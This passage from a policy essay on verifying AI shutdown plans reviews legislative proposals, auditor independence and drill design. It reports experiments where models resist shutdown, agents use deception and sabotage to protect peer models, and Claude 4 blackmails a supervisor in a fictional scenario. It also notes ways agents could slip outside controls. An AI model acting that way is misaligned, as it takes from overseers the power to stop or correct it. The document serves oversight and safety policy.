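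A failed drill should lead to a repair and a second drill, without a fine. Otherwise developers will design drills they are sure to pass. Fines make more sense for skipping a drill or misreporting one.

### What the proposals would require

The fuller scheme, in California's November report, is still only a recommendation. An independent verification organization would test each large developer's shutdown plan, and a senior official would certify it. Developers would also have to run exercises on ways a shutdown might fail. The certificate should name the drill the official relied on, its date and anything that stayed on, because its reliability depends on that evidence.

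The exercises would address the three failures described earlier: a model that resists shutdown, weights that end up elsewhere, and outsiders who get into the shutdown controls. For the first, testers could build an imitation of the management system, give a copy of the model the access its agents normally have, and see whether staff can still shut it down. The imitation should have no connection to the internet or the real system, given what happened in OpenAI's evaluations. For the second, testers could try to move a harmless file the size of the weights out of the store that holds them and time how long staff take to notice. For the third, the developer could hire security testers to attack the emergency logins.

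According to Wiblin, companies would have to prove that they comply, and a court could require that proof before they develop further models. The burden of proof matters for shutdown because an outsider can rarely prove that a switch would fail. If the state had to prove it, a developer could benefit from keeping poor records.

A California State Assembly analysis of a bill on AI auditors describes independent verification organizations as, in effect, super-auditors who can judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. A shutdown plan needs that kind of judgement because an ordinary compliance check might only confirm that the plan exists.

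Evaluators would need some protection from the companies they check. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs. The news organisation CalMatters reports that California would license the auditors, could revoke a licence for lack of independence or expertise, and would consider having officials assign the work. Qualified evaluators are scarce, but shutdown checks should be easier to staff than tests of dangerous abilities, because much of the work resembles the disaster-recovery checks that banks and cloud companies already run.

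Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, once a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to verify this through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Because the list uses "or", the department could rely on telemetry alone, which the company collects itself. The bill sets no deadline for the check. The department would have to report to Congress on the incident, the company and the actions ordered, but not explicitly on whether the shutdown worked.

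The bill does not expressly require a drill, so a company might not test its shutdown switch until a real emergency. The department could check earlier, because it would have the power to investigate and to demand documents and testimony. It could also use its rule on shutdown capabilities to ask for drill records.

The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period is sensible for faults that staff find in drills, because it rewards companies for looking. But it applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. Under a literal reading, a company whose switch failed during an emergency could spend 30 days repairing it and owe nothing, when the maximum penalty for that period would otherwise be $600 million. Congress should exclude emergency orders from the grace period.

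The bill's exclusion for structured testing raises a similar problem, because a drill is arguably a structured test. If a model interfered with a drill, the company might not have to report the result the department would most want to see. A separate duty to report drill failures, with no penalty attached, would fix this.

### Experiments on interference with shutdown

Researchers have tested whether models interfere with shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the best-known experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that began publishing this work in 2025. They gave 13 models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request for a problem would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later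 problems.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

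Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about what the researchers wanted. The company's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting and attributed the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that complying with the shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that it also disappeared in three leading models when the team explained how to comply or gave a reason for the shutdown.

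Palisade's researchers largely agree that the models were trying to finish the task, and say they never claimed the models had a general drive to survive. People still disagree about how much this excuses the behaviour. One reader commenting on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. The reader argued that a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals but not find that reason strong enough to override an explicit order, and that longer training on long tasks could strengthen the reason. The reply was that the experiment shows only a model protecting the task it has just received, and adds little evidence of self-preservation in general.

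Thorstad thinks the experiment is weak support for fears of catastrophe because it covers one task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and the resistance that survived clearer instructions came largely from one of the 13 models. Those objections are fair, but someone designing a shutdown plan needs less evidence to take resistance seriously. If each of 10,000 replicas had a separate 2% chance of ignoring a shutdown instruction, which is the lowest rate found for Grok 4, about 200 would keep running. A plan that depends on the model's compliance would therefore fail.

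In later experiments by researchers at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, models used deception and sabotage to keep other models from being turned off, as reported in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The researchers called this "peer preservation".

Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues, from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, studied similar behaviour in 2026. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), they placed agents together in an environment where one faced shutdown. The agents were told only to explore the environment, so they could not have been protecting an assigned task. Across 17 models, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

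The rate of interference depended heavily on the setting. It was higher when more agents took part or the shutdown looked more final, and lower when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger to the others or the environment presented shutdown as routine. An explicit ban reduced the interference but did not end it. Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped it almost completely, but the rate rose again if the task itself triggered the shutdown.

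Because the results vary so much, 38.3% is a poor forecast for any real service. Most commercial agents have a task, and an unrelated task nearly removed the effect. The figure is also an average across 17 models, which may differ as much as Grok 4 and GPT-5 did. Some of the agents' messages described shutdown as murder, a detail in the headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026). These messages are weak evidence about motives, because models learn from human writing in which people talk about death this way.

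The result for tasks that trigger a shutdown has the clearest practical use. A person or a simple script, rather than an AI agent, should run a developer's emergency shutdown procedure. A developer might want to use an agent because agents already do much of its engineering, but that agent's task would be to shut down other agents, which is close to the situation in which interference returned.

### Stopping the model from outside

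In these experiments, the agents could access the shutdown mechanism. A model that can read and change its environment may be able to interfere with a script there, but it can't continue computing after someone ends the process on the server. The results therefore imply that the controls have to be somewhere the model can't access, which an inspector can check directly. They don't imply that 38% of real shutdowns would fail.

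| Where the stop happens | Does the model have to cooperate? | What could still go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | Yes | The model ignores it | That the plan works without this step |
| Credentials | No | An agent has an unlisted key or can issue new ones | Which accounts can issue keys, and whether any model can use them |
| Servers | No | An agent controls the management software | That the emergency logins are on a separate system |
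| Power | No | A copy is running in another building | That the inventory gives the location of every replica |

The separation can be lost without anyone deciding to remove it. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent access to the management software to fix a fault, then forget to revoke it. A check from January may therefore be wrong by June. The inspector should ask for the current list of accounts that models can use, along with every change since the last drill.

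A stop from outside also can't undo what an agent did beforehand, including anything it may have done because it had learned of the planned shutdown. Developers try to catch such actions by monitoring what their agents do and write, but monitoring frontier models is getting harder, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The drill should therefore include a search for what the agents left behind, and staff should plan real shutdowns on systems that the model can't read.

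A shutdown also depends on the people who order it. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 was given fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal the supervisor's affair unless the plan was cancelled. Ending the replicas would have worked in that scenario, but only if someone went ahead with it. At least two people should therefore each be able to stop the model alone, and surprise drills should sometimes start with the first of them unavailable.
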